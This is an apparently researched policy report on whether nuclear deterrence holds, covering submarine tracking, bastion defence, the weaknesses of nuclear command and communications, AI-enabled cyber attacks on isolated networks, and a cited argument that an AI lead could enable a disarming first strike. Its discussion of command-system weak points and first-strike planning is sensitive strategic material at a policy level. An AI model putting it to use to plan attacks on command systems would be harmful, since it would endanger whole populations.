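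Missile range also determines how much ocean a submarine can use. Public estimates put the range of China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, at about 10,000 kilometres. That is enough to reach Seattle from the Bohai Gulf, about 8,600 kilometres away, but not from Hainan, about 11,000 kilometres away. The Bohai is well protected but very shallow, so a Chinese captain may have to choose between operating in deep water and staying within range of the continental United States.

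India's problem is similar. Its K-4 missile has a reported range of 3,500 kilometres, and Beijing is about 4,000 kilometres from the submarine base at Visakhapatnam. To threaten Beijing, an Indian submarine has to patrol in the northern part of the Bay of Bengal, which gives a Chinese attack submarine a much smaller area to search.

### One boat at sea or several

When Britain has one missile submarine on patrol, the other three are in port or under repair, where an attacker's missiles could hit them. The attacker then needs to find only one submarine. It could station attack submarines off western Scotland and try to follow each missile submarine that leaves until it succeeds.

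The table shows how much of the year an opponent would be trailing every boat at sea at once if it trailed each boat for a fixed share of the time and each trail were independent of the others.

| Boats at sea | Trails each boat 10% of the time | Trails each boat 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 4 days | 91 days |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 11 days |
| 8 | under a second | 1.4 days |

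A second boat therefore helps a great deal if trailing is hard, and much less if the opponent is good at it.

If a country has only one submarine on patrol, a reactor fault or a collision like the one between HMS *Vanguard* and *Le Triomphant* could also leave it with none on patrol until it got another to sea.

The consequences of losing missile submarines depend on what other nuclear weapons a country has. China's submarines are probably easier to find than Britain's, but China would still have hundreds of missiles on land. France would still have its nuclear-armed aircraft. Britain has no other nuclear weapons, so an attacker that sank the boat on patrol and destroyed the rest in port would disarm it, though the attacker would still have to worry about Britain's ally, the United States.

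Shrikumar, in *The Sea Got Darker*, writes that no nuclear power can be certain of sinking an opponent's whole missile-submarine fleet in a surprise attack. The claim is weakest when the opponent is India, Shrikumar's own country, because an attacker could target all three of its boats in port when none is at sea.

### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The main evidence that missile submarines can be vulnerable comes from the Cold War. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, describes how the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines with seabed hydrophones, patrol aircraft and quiet attack submarines.

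The Soviet Yankee class appeared in 1968. According to the Naval Submarine League, its missiles initially had a range of about 2,400 kilometres, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast. Those sailing from the Arctic had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States and its allies were listening for them.

An early American seabed array had 40 hydrophones along about 300 metres of cable. The machinery and propellers of Soviet submarines gave off steady tones, which computers on shore could pick out of the noise. According to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, in 1962 the station on Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the Greenland–Iceland–Britain gap, more than 6,000 kilometres away. Modern sonars may struggle to detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away.

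The arrays gave only a rough position. Aircraft then dropped floating hydrophones to narrow this down, or an attack submarine intercepted the target and trailed it. If the attack submarine lost contact, the arrays and aircraft could often find the target again and direct the attack submarine back to it. Some of these trails lasted for an entire Soviet patrol.

USS *Batfish* set out in 1978 to follow a Yankee in this way. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, its captain, Thomas Evans, said the aim was to stay well behind the target but close enough to hear its machinery and propeller. This worked because *Batfish* was the quieter boat.

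The small number of targets also helped. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that in the early and mid-1970s the Soviet Union usually had about three Yankees on patrol in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific, and kept only about 15% of its missile submarines on such patrols. The US Navy had dozens of attack submarines, so it could assign several to each target.

The United States also used the arrays to make its own submarines quieter. The arrays picked up sounds from American boats, including noise from worn machinery, and engineers then tried to eliminate those sounds. Cote thinks this contest between American listeners and designers helped the United States stay ahead. But the advantage came mostly from careful engineering, and the Navy always expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

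### Longer missiles, bastions and quieter boats

The Soviet Union first reduced its exposure by building longer-range missiles. From 1973, its Delta submarines carried missiles that could fly about 5,600 to 7,200 kilometres. The submarines could hit the United States from the Barents Sea or from beneath the Arctic ice, without passing the listening arrays in the Atlantic.

The Soviet Navy could now keep its missile submarines in bastions, areas of sea near home guarded by attack submarines, surface ships and aircraft. An American submarine that came looking for a Delta there would therefore be at risk itself.

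American experts had expected the Soviet Delta submarines to be quiet and were embarrassed in 1976 to find that they were not. The first unexpectedly quiet Soviet submarine was the Victor III attack submarine, which entered service in 1978. In the 1980s the Akula was almost as quiet as American submarines, partly because the Soviet Union had obtained advanced Japanese milling machines for shaping propellers. One American told Cote that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and follow a single submarine.

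Soviet missile submarines remained louder than the best Soviet attack submarines, but they became safer, mainly because they no longer had to go where the United States was best at listening. The JL-3 missile may protect China's submarines in the same way, even if they never become as quiet as American ones.

### How good was the tracking?

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States was far better at finding hidden nuclear forces than most scholars believe. Ross (2015) explains in *Article Review 41* that they support this with a detailed history of American intelligence programmes. The programmes for finding submarines included seabed arrays, ships towing long lines of hydrophones, and the interception of Soviet signals.

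*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the late 1980s. He recalled that his intelligence officer could identify individual Soviet submarines. "We could do a body count and know exactly where they were," he said, adding that American attack submarines were following the ones at sea. Satellites recorded when missile submarines left port and returned, and acoustic sensors supplied most of the information while they were at sea.

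If Jeremiah was right, bastions had not made Soviet submarines in the Pacific safe, even 15 years after the first Deltas. His account is important evidence because he saw the secret reports. But he was recalling events from about a decade earlier, he described only one of the two Soviet fleets with missile submarines, and he didn't say how often the trailing submarines lost contact. Some Soviet missile submarines are known to have reached the open Atlantic and Pacific undetected in earlier years.

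Cote writes that almost all public assessments were pessimistic about whether American submarines could have won a campaign inside the bastions. Shallow water and quieter Soviet boats would have shortened detection ranges. The analysts lacked the information Jeremiah had, though he never had to carry out the attack.

Ross expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green warn readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones. They make a good case that the United States could often follow Soviet missile submarines. It is much less clear that the United States could have destroyed them all before any fired. Even destroying them all would have left the Soviet Union with its land-based missiles, so the tracking is better evidence about how vulnerable the submarines were than about whether the United States could have disarmed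 the Soviet Union.

### The Maritime Strategy of 1986

In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, published the Navy's Maritime Strategy. Under this strategy, American attack submarines would enter the bastions early in a war with the Soviet Union and start sinking Soviet missile submarines while the fighting was still conventional.

The Navy hoped that each missile submarine it sank would shift the nuclear balance in America's favour, which might persuade Moscow to end the war. It also hoped the threat would force the Soviet Navy to keep its best forces near home, away from the convoys carrying troops and supplies to Europe. The Soviet Union had reacted similarly before, when it moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankee-class submarines there.

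The strategy rested on a new understanding that one of the Soviet Navy's main missions was to protect its missile submarines. Herrick (1979) found evidence of this in Soviet military writings, and secret sources later supported his view. Many American admirals had previously assumed that the Soviet Navy would attack convoys, as German submarines had done in both world wars. Ford and Rosenberg report that by 1982 American intelligence expected the two most powerful Soviet fleets to commit virtually all their forces to defending northern waters.

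Moscow probably knew before the 1986 article that its missile submarines were targets. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred this from official American statements since 1970.

Critics feared that Soviet leaders who were losing their missile submarines would fire the remaining missiles while they still could. Admiral William Small, who had been the Navy's second-in-command, later said that "no one knew or should have tried to really know" whether the strategy would be destabilising. He saw it simply as an option worth considering. But the plan depended on Soviet leaders choosing to negotiate as they lost submarines, so its effect on them was the most important thing to know.

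Ford and Rosenberg suggest the strategy might have been useful even as a bluff, because it played on Soviet fears in peacetime. That could explain why the Navy advertised it. But this doesn't answer the critics, because Soviet leaders who believed the bluff could also have been frightened into firing early.

### Do new sensors help the defender more?

Russia and China still keep their missile submarines near home to protect them. Stefanick puts Russia's main patrol areas in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea. Each country's submarines have about 3 million square kilometres to patrol.

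Stefanick argues that new sensors, drones and mines will help these defenders more than they help a distant hunter. The defender can run cables to shore, replace broken equipment and recharge its drones nearby. Its drones can be noisy because they don't need to hide. A hunter's drones have to travel thousands of kilometres, stay quiet and avoid everything the defender has put in the water.

Active sonar is more useful to a defender than to a hunter. A hunter that sends out a pulse reveals itself, but a defender can put the sound source in one place and silent receivers in many others. An intruding submarine can hear the source but cannot tell where the receivers are. The defender could also lay mines that it activates remotely, and send aircraft to follow up anything its sensors detect.

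AI may widen this advantage, because a defender with fixed sensors and records of its own vessels' positions has far better training data than a hunter can collect on occasional visits.

The defender still couldn't watch everything. Stefanick cites measurements from the Yellow Sea in which one type of active sonar had a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres. At a range of 5 kilometres, covering a bastion of 3 million square kilometres would take about 38,000 sensors, but covering a line 250 kilometres long would take only about 25. The defender would do better to concentrate its sensors on ports, narrow passages and the routes its submarines use.

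Mines could also work against the defender. If an attacker secretly laid them outside a submarine base, missile submarines might be unable to leave until the defender had cleared a path, which is slow. The defender can reduce this risk by regularly surveying the seabed for changes.

### Where the defender's advantage runs out

Stefanick makes this argument about the United States, Russia and China. The argument is weaker for a country with one boat at sea. In the earlier example, the defender's sensors detect intruders three times as often as the intruders detect missile submarines. If the defender drives away every intruder it detects, each intruder has a 25% chance of finding a missile submarine before being detected.

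If ten intruders hunt a single boat, there is a 94% chance that at least one finds it. If the same ten are split evenly among five boats, the chance that they find all five is about 1.6%. To reduce the single boat's risk to 1.6%, the defender would have to detect intruders about 600 times as often as the intruders detected missile submarines. A detection advantage that protects a five-boat fleet very well may therefore do little to protect a single boat.

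In practice, the defender would notice the problem long before it had driven away nine submarines. It could send more boats to sea or keep the lone boat in a better-protected area. But a small navy may have no other boat ready, and the intruders it drives away in peacetime can come back.

Being close to home helps less against a technologically superior opponent, because nearby sensors are useful only if they can detect the intruder. Stefanick expects the United States, Russia and China to improve at roughly the same pace. They did not in the Cold War, and American submarines were apparently able to trail Soviet ones even though the Soviet Union had the advantage of being close to home.

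The defender is better placed today than in the 1970s in one respect, because active sonar reduces the advantage of having quieter submarines. A superior opponent could still jam the sensors, cut their cables or deploy decoys. Stefanick describes a 2023 proposal from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, for US attack submarines to use jamming, decoys and drones to fight their way into bastions.

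The defender also needs to control the air and the sea surface so that its patrol aircraft and ships can operate. China could plausibly do this near its own coast, where it has strong air defences. A much weaker navy might lose control within days, leaving its missile submarines in a small bastion with few defences left, where they could be in more danger than in the open ocean.

### How a conventional war could threaten missile submarines

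Missile submarines could come under attack in a conventional war even if nobody had decided to target them. In a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, American submarines would hunt Chinese attack submarines, which threaten aircraft carriers and supply ships. Some of those attack submarines share a base on Hainan with missile submarines and use the same waters.

An American captain who detected a faint contact there might not be able to tell which kind it was, and waiting for a clearer signal would give the other submarine time to fire first.

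Attacks on other targets would make the problem worse. The radars, patrol aircraft and seabed sensors that help China find American attack submarines also protect its missile submarines. The United States would have good reasons to destroy these systems in a conventional war, but Chinese leaders would see part of their nuclear force losing its defences.

If each of China's six missile submarines had a 5% chance per week of being sunk by mistake, China would lose an average of two over eight weeks. Its leaders could not tell whether the sinkings were accidents or the start of a campaign to disarm them. Even a truthful American denial would be hard to believe, because a government planning such a campaign would say the same thing.

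American statements give China some reason to suspect that the United States intends to target its missile submarines. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that an armed Jin-class submarine would give China a capability "that must be countered", though countering it could also mean missile defence. The retired intelligence officer who testified that year said the Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Stefanick also quotes the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes, who wrote in 2020 that the Navy was again considering attacks on Russia's bastions.

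The United States has fewer attack submarines available to hunt China's missile submarines than it had during the Cold War. In 1985 it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific, nearly twice as many as in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, it would also need them to sink invasion ships, protect carriers and watch Russia and North Korea. Stefanick therefore thinks the safety of China's missile submarines will depend partly on how many attack submarines the United States is willing to divert from the conventional war.

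Following China's missile submarines is a smaller task in peacetime, because usually only about one is at sea. In a crisis, China could send out several more, and the best time to start following them would be as they left port. That would give China a reason to send them out early and the United States a reason to move attack submarines close to Hainan at the same time. Each side could easily mistake the other's precaution for preparation to attack.

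David Logan, a specialist on China's nuclear forces whom Stefanick cites, suggests that the United States may have to accept some conventional disadvantage to reduce this risk, for instance by limiting anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines. This would be a serious disadvantage, because if American captains held their fire whenever they were unsure which kind of submarine they had found, Chinese attack submarines could shelter in the same waters as the missile submarines and come out to sink American ships.

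## Could an attack on command and communications prevent retaliation?

A missile submarine can survive an attack and still fail to retaliate, because its crew normally needs an order to fire. An attacker who cannot find every submarine might therefore try to kill the leaders who would give the order, or cut the links that would carry it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, command posts, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response.

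Most public information is about the American system. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that it consists of more than 150 separate systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) estimates that there are more than 200, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute estimates more than 250.

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the system follows an "always/never" rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because every extra person or route that can pass on an order makes the network harder to silence, but also adds a point where an error could occur or an impostor could send a false order.

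### From warning sensor to launch order

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. American procedures call for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, because the same fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. The Defense Department issued guidance on this after two false alarms of a Soviet attack, one caused by a training tape at the warning centre in 1979 and the other by a faulty computer chip in 1980.

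If the signs of an attack look real, officers hold a series of conference calls with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. Missiles from another continent may leave 15 to 30 minutes for this, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few. The president can give the order from the White House, Air Force One or an airborne command post, using codes from a card to prove that the order is genuine. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the launch crews a short encrypted message by several routes at once. The crews check its codes, and no one can fire a weapon alone.

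| Part of the American system | Fixed or mobile | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | In orbit | Radars give a second source of warning | A few large satellites do most of the work |
| Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota | Fixed | Overlapping coverage of northern routes | Known locations; gaps to the south |
| Pentagon command centre | Fixed | Other command posts can take over | Known location |
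| Raven Rock and Cheyenne Mountain command posts | Fixed and buried | Rock overhead | Known locations; weapons that penetrate the ground |
| E-4B and E-6B command aircraft | Mobile | Movement; shielding against electromagnetic pulses | Few aircraft, which need runways and refuelling |
| Communications satellites | In orbit | Signals that resist jamming; radio as a backup | Anti-satellite weapons |
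| Very-low-frequency transmitters | Fixed on land, mobile on the E-6B | Each kind backs up the other | The land stations are large and easy to find |

General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is now adding many smaller ones in several orbits, so that losing a few would matter less.

### Reaching a submerged submarine

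Submerged submarines rely on very-low-frequency radio for their orders, though even this fades quickly in seawater. At 20 kilohertz, each metre of seawater cuts the signal's power to about a third, so only about one part in 75,000 is left at 10 metres. A submarine can stay deeper than that if it trails an antenna near the surface. The submarine does not have to reply, so receiving an order need not reveal its position.

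A 20-kilohertz radio wave is 15 kilometres long, so transmitting it efficiently takes an enormous antenna. On land, this requires a large station that an attacker can easily locate. The E-6B aircraft serves as a backup, transmitting through a very long wire that trails behind it. It can also launch land-based missiles if their control centres stop working, and it carries a general or admiral who can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures if the command posts on the ground are gone. Because one aircraft can replace several parts of the network, it is an especially valuable target.

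How long an attacker must block these signals depends on which weapons it wants to stop. Blocking orders to missile silos for half an hour might be enough, because the attacker's warheads could destroy the silos in that time. A submarine can wait for months, and Stefanick's example suggests that finding a whole fleet would also take months. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack could give the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers. But unless the attacker was already tracking nearly all the submarines, it would have to keep blocking the signals for a long time while the defender repaired its transmitters and sent up more aircraft.

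### How AI could help an attacker strike leaders and relays

Winter-Levy thinks AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts on land, target airborne ones and attack warning satellites. Finding a command post in a truck is much like finding a mobile launcher, but a launcher can stay silent for long periods, while a command post eventually has to communicate. AI could look for patterns in those transmissions. It could also combine reports on leaders' movements and plan a strike so that weapons reached leaders, radars and relay stations at nearly the same moment.

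AI is much less useful against deep bunkers, because better tracking doesn't help an attacker destroy them. Lalwani said that some lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. However, a bunker's antennas and cables have to reach the surface, so an attack could leave the people inside alive but unable to send an order.

Airborne command posts are hard to attack because they move quickly and can fly beyond the range of ground radar. Because the Earth is curved, a ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres only out to about 410 kilometres. Satellites can observe these aircraft from above, and Hays lists satellites among the growing threats to them. But an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 450 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 640,000 square kilometres.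 This is roughly 500 times the area a missile truck could reach in the same time. An attacker would need to keep tracking the aircraft and steer a weapon towards it, or already have a weapon close by.

This protection begins only when the aircraft take off. On a runway they are as exposed as any bomber, so a surprise attack threatens them far more than an attack after several days of crisis.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed about software flaws

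Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and the hardest to assess. Much of the recent evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

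*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. The group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

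The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models for this work, so some of the rise probably came from people searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

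Britain's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts on one of the institute's two simulated networks, and no other model ever completed it. Quinn reports on the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic released a modestly stronger model, Mythos 5, in June, and AI has kept improving since, so the failures in these tests are weaker evidence about current models than the successes are.

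### What this means for isolated military networks

Nuclear command software is secret, so an attacker can't simply get a copy and test it repeatedly, as anyone can with a web browser. Some of the older equipment is also analogue. An attacker would have to identify the software and reach the network before an AI model's skill with software flaws became useful. Jon Lindsay, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack nuclear command, control and communications through cyber operations, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and hidden control "cannot be overstated".

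Isolation is not always complete, though. After the SolarWinds intrusion into American government computers in 2020, the Department of Energy said that the malware had reached only its business networks. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) warns that networks that organisations call separate often turn out to be connected, and that careless staff can let an intruder into a network even if it has no outside connection. Hays adds that the risk is growing as the United States connects old equipment to new digital parts.

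The test on curl may make nuclear command systems seem more secure than they are. Thousands of outsiders can inspect curl's code, and its maintainers had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. Far fewer people have seen the code in a nuclear command system, so it could contain flaws that wider scrutiny would have caught. The system's owner can search the code with AI before an attacker can get hold of it, but the strict certification that NC3 equipment must pass could slow repairs.

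Specialists disagree about how far AI will change cyber conflict in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that attackers have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects because they lacked experts, struggled with secrecy rules and could not predict the results of their operations. He expects AI to help attackers mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. The National Academies also expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026).

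The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* replies that automated operations may be faster but are more likely to go wrong or get caught, and it expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. Small Wars Journal (2026) expects Mythos to lead to a constant low-level contest over military networks and supplies rather than one decisive strike. The danger of getting caught and Sulmeyer's point about unpredictable effects matter especially for NC3. A shortage of experts is probably a smaller obstacle for a major power, which would assign its best people to an operation against NC3.

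AI could also help more actors break into these networks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than those of 2025 had. Novices are very unlikely to disable a nuclear command system, but if they broke into a connected network during a crisis, its owner might blame an enemy government.

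### Three obstacles to a disarming cyber attack

Winter-Levy names redundancy, discovery and testing as the main obstacles. Redundancy means an order can travel by several routes that use different frequencies, equipment and software. If an attacker had a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes, it would have only a 59% chance of blocking them all. As with a fleet of similar submarines, a weakness shared by all the routes could raise that chance to nearly 90%.

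*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the damage an attack can do depends on the structure of the network. The United States has so many kinds of warning sensor that disabling one would make little difference, and AI can help fill the gap by combining data from the rest. But the data flows into a few large processing centres, and losing one of those could be far more serious. There are even fewer command posts, which Schneider considers the most dangerous targets and also the hardest to reach.

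An attacker would probably need to be inside the network well before a war began, and might be found at any time. If the defender has a 5% chance of discovering each intrusion in any given month, one intrusion has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If the attack depends on five intrusions, the chance that all five last a year is less than 5%. A routine software update could also close the way in without the defender noticing the intruder. If the defender did notice, it could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing a nuclear attack.

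The attacker cannot test its plan on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. It can build a replica, but the replica will contain only what its spies have discovered. If they missed a backup radio, the attack could work on the replica and fail on the real network. AI could fill in some of the gaps with good guesses and run thousands of rehearsals, but rehearsing without the missing radio would not reveal that it exists.

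Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. Schneider thinks that corrupting information is more dangerous than destroying equipment, because operators who find one false report may stop trusting everything else on their screens. Commanders might then hold back, which would help the attacker, or panic, which could cause the launch that the attack was meant to prevent. Schneider finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, particularly ones with a cyber cause, but none of those people was under nuclear attack at the time.

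### Retaliation after the leaders are lost

Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if an attacker kills their leaders. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines. The captains follow set procedures to judge whether a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain. If they conclude that it has, they open their letters and follow the instructions, which are secret but may be to fire back.

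The letters make cutting off a British submarine's communications much less useful, because a long silence from home is one of the signs of a successful attack. The attacker would also have to sink the submarine, or gamble that the letter did not order retaliation. The arrangement works only if the crew can fire without a code from shore. It also places great responsibility on a captain who may have very little information. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters.

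Russia's equivalent is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War and Russia has reportedly kept. Accounts differ on how automatic it is. Winter-Levy describes a system designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership had been destroyed. The Modern War Institute calls it semi-automated and says it would bypass the normal chain of command and pass authority downwards.

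The difference matters for safety because a person in a bunker might recognise a false alarm that a machine would act on. It matters less to an attacker, who in either case could not count on stopping a Russian response by killing the leaders in Moscow. The attacker would also have to disable Perimeter, and could not test whether it had succeeded.

North Korea has publicly made a similar threat. A 2022 law provides that if an attack endangers its command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". Nobody outside the country knows whether it has the equipment to do this. Like launch on warning, such arrangements make a strike on leaders less attractive but increase the damage a mistake could do.

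### Entanglement

A state could also attack a nuclear opponent's NC3 without intending to disarm that opponent. In 2018 the nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued that the danger comes from "entanglement", the use of the same satellites, radars and communication links for both conventional and nuclear forces. As Schneider explains his reasoning, each side in a conventional war has strong incentives to attack the systems that help the other side fight. If those systems also carry nuclear warnings or orders, the victim may see its nuclear command network failing and conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

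The American Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites can carry nuclear orders, but Hays reports that the United States uses them mainly for conventional communications. In a war over Taiwan, China might jam or attack them to disrupt American ships and aircraft. American leaders would then have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether China only wanted to win the conventional battle. Acton stressed that attacks on either side's systems could lead to escalation, and that scholars had scarcely considered attacks on American systems since the Cold War.

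For most of the nuclear age, missile warning relied on a few satellites that rarely had a conventional role. Schneider points out that with digital networks, the same centres now process data for both nuclear warning and conventional war, partly because AI works better with more data. This makes the whole network harder to blind, but it also gives an enemy a reason to attack the centres in a conventional war.

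Schneider proposes that the main danger depends on how a country builds its network:

| | A few large hubs | Many small, well-connected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Leaders use nuclear weapons because they misread a conventional attack | Complexity leads to accidental use |
| Nuclear only | An attacker sees a chance to disable the network and strikes first | Hardest to disable, but costly and inefficient |

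These hypotheses are untested because there has been no nuclear war, but they show why separating nuclear from conventional systems is not a complete solution. A small, dedicated nuclear network would be harder to attack by mistake, but an enemy that wanted to disable it would know what to hit.

Schneider cites scholars who are more optimistic. Some found that cyber operations rarely made crises more violent, both in past cases and in war games. Others argue that shared networks encourage restraint because attacking them also harms civilians. However, most of the real operations did not target nuclear command systems, so they are better evidence of how governments react to stolen data or damaged machinery than of what leaders would do if they feared losing the ability to retaliate.

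### AI in the American modernisation programme

The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment, and Hays examines what role AI should play. Strategic Command has said it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but the government has not explicitly decided to put AI into the most critical parts of the decision process.

Hays sees several useful roles for AI. It could help distinguish a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight, which might give leaders more time to talk. It could also find new routes for messages after jamming or a cyber attack, and help work out which forces had survived a first strike, both of which would directly strengthen the ability to retaliate.

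He sorts possible uses by risk:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Launching weapons without human approval; judging an attack with a model nobody can explain; giving advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Choosing which information leaders see first; rerouting messages in a way that leaves out a key decision-maker; helping to select targets |
| Low | Predicting when equipment will need repair; monitoring sensors and links; running training exercises |

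These levels are less distinct than they appear in the table. A program that monitors sensors for faults is low-risk, but if it hides data from a sensor it classifies as broken, it changes what the president knows about an attack.

Hays recommends that the United States value resilience over speed and build systems that people can understand and independent experts can audit. Hays also recommends giving human operators time and real choices instead of a nominal right to object, and protecting AI components against deception and cyber attack. The last two recommendations are to prepare for rival AI systems to react to each other in unexpected ways, and to use AI to support planning and damage assessment after an attack without letting it escalate automatically.

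Hays's warning about speed draws on a 1988 incident in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. The crew had an advanced combat system but very little time. He worries that AI could similarly shorten nuclear decision-making if officers act on its first assessment without waiting for a second sensor to confirm it.

Many of the cheaper warning satellites now going into orbit have not gone through the rigorous process that certified the older ones for nuclear use. Hays asks how much weight their data should carry when a president has minutes to decide. An AI system that combined the data would have to set that weight. Its developers would have no data from a real nuclear attack, so they would have to rely on test launches and simulations, and an opponent could try to make a real attack look different from both.

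## Could a large lead in AI make a disarming strike possible?

Sanchez and Stefanick based their forecasts on sensors that already exist or that physicists can foresee. AI could make those forecasts wrong by inventing something new, or by making it affordable to build huge numbers of systems that are now too expensive.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues mainly for the second possibility in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that a country well ahead in AI could then afford everything it needed to disarm a rival.

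### Pimpale's plan for a first strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that these tasks have protected deterrence because they are too expensive, not because they are physically impossible.

With cheaper hardware, the attacker would build large fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

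A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. The AI in this scenario can do almost all routine office work and most programming but need not be superintelligent. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead would need two to five years to build the whole system.

He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Bombers would be on their runways and mobile launchers in their garages, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. China currently has about one at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, probably before leaders could order a response.

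Cheap sensors do not help if they can't pick up the signal. Radar can't detect slow, deep submarines, and lasers can't detect submarines through cloud.

### Would AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side must pay to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has a tenfold cost advantage. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, which would give the defender the tenfold advantage instead.

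However, that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one.

| Cut in cost | Price of interceptor | Spending needed to offset each $1 spent on missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Two- to threefold | about $3–5 million | about $3–5 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 |

Even the tenfold cut is hard to derive from his own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on overheads such as finance, legal work and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on making and launching their products.

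If AI made all the research and overheads free, total spending would fall by 49–69%, a two- to threefold cut. The remaining 31–51% is the cost of manufacturing and materials. For a tenfold cut, that cost would also have to fall by about two-thirds if it makes up 31% of spending, or by 80% if it makes up 51%.

Pimpale argues that AI could also lower manufacturing costs by making bought-in components cheaper, since most of their price pays for design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI halved manufacturing costs, the total cost would fall roughly four- to sixfold. He expects bigger savings on military products, where security rules and paperwork add to the price.

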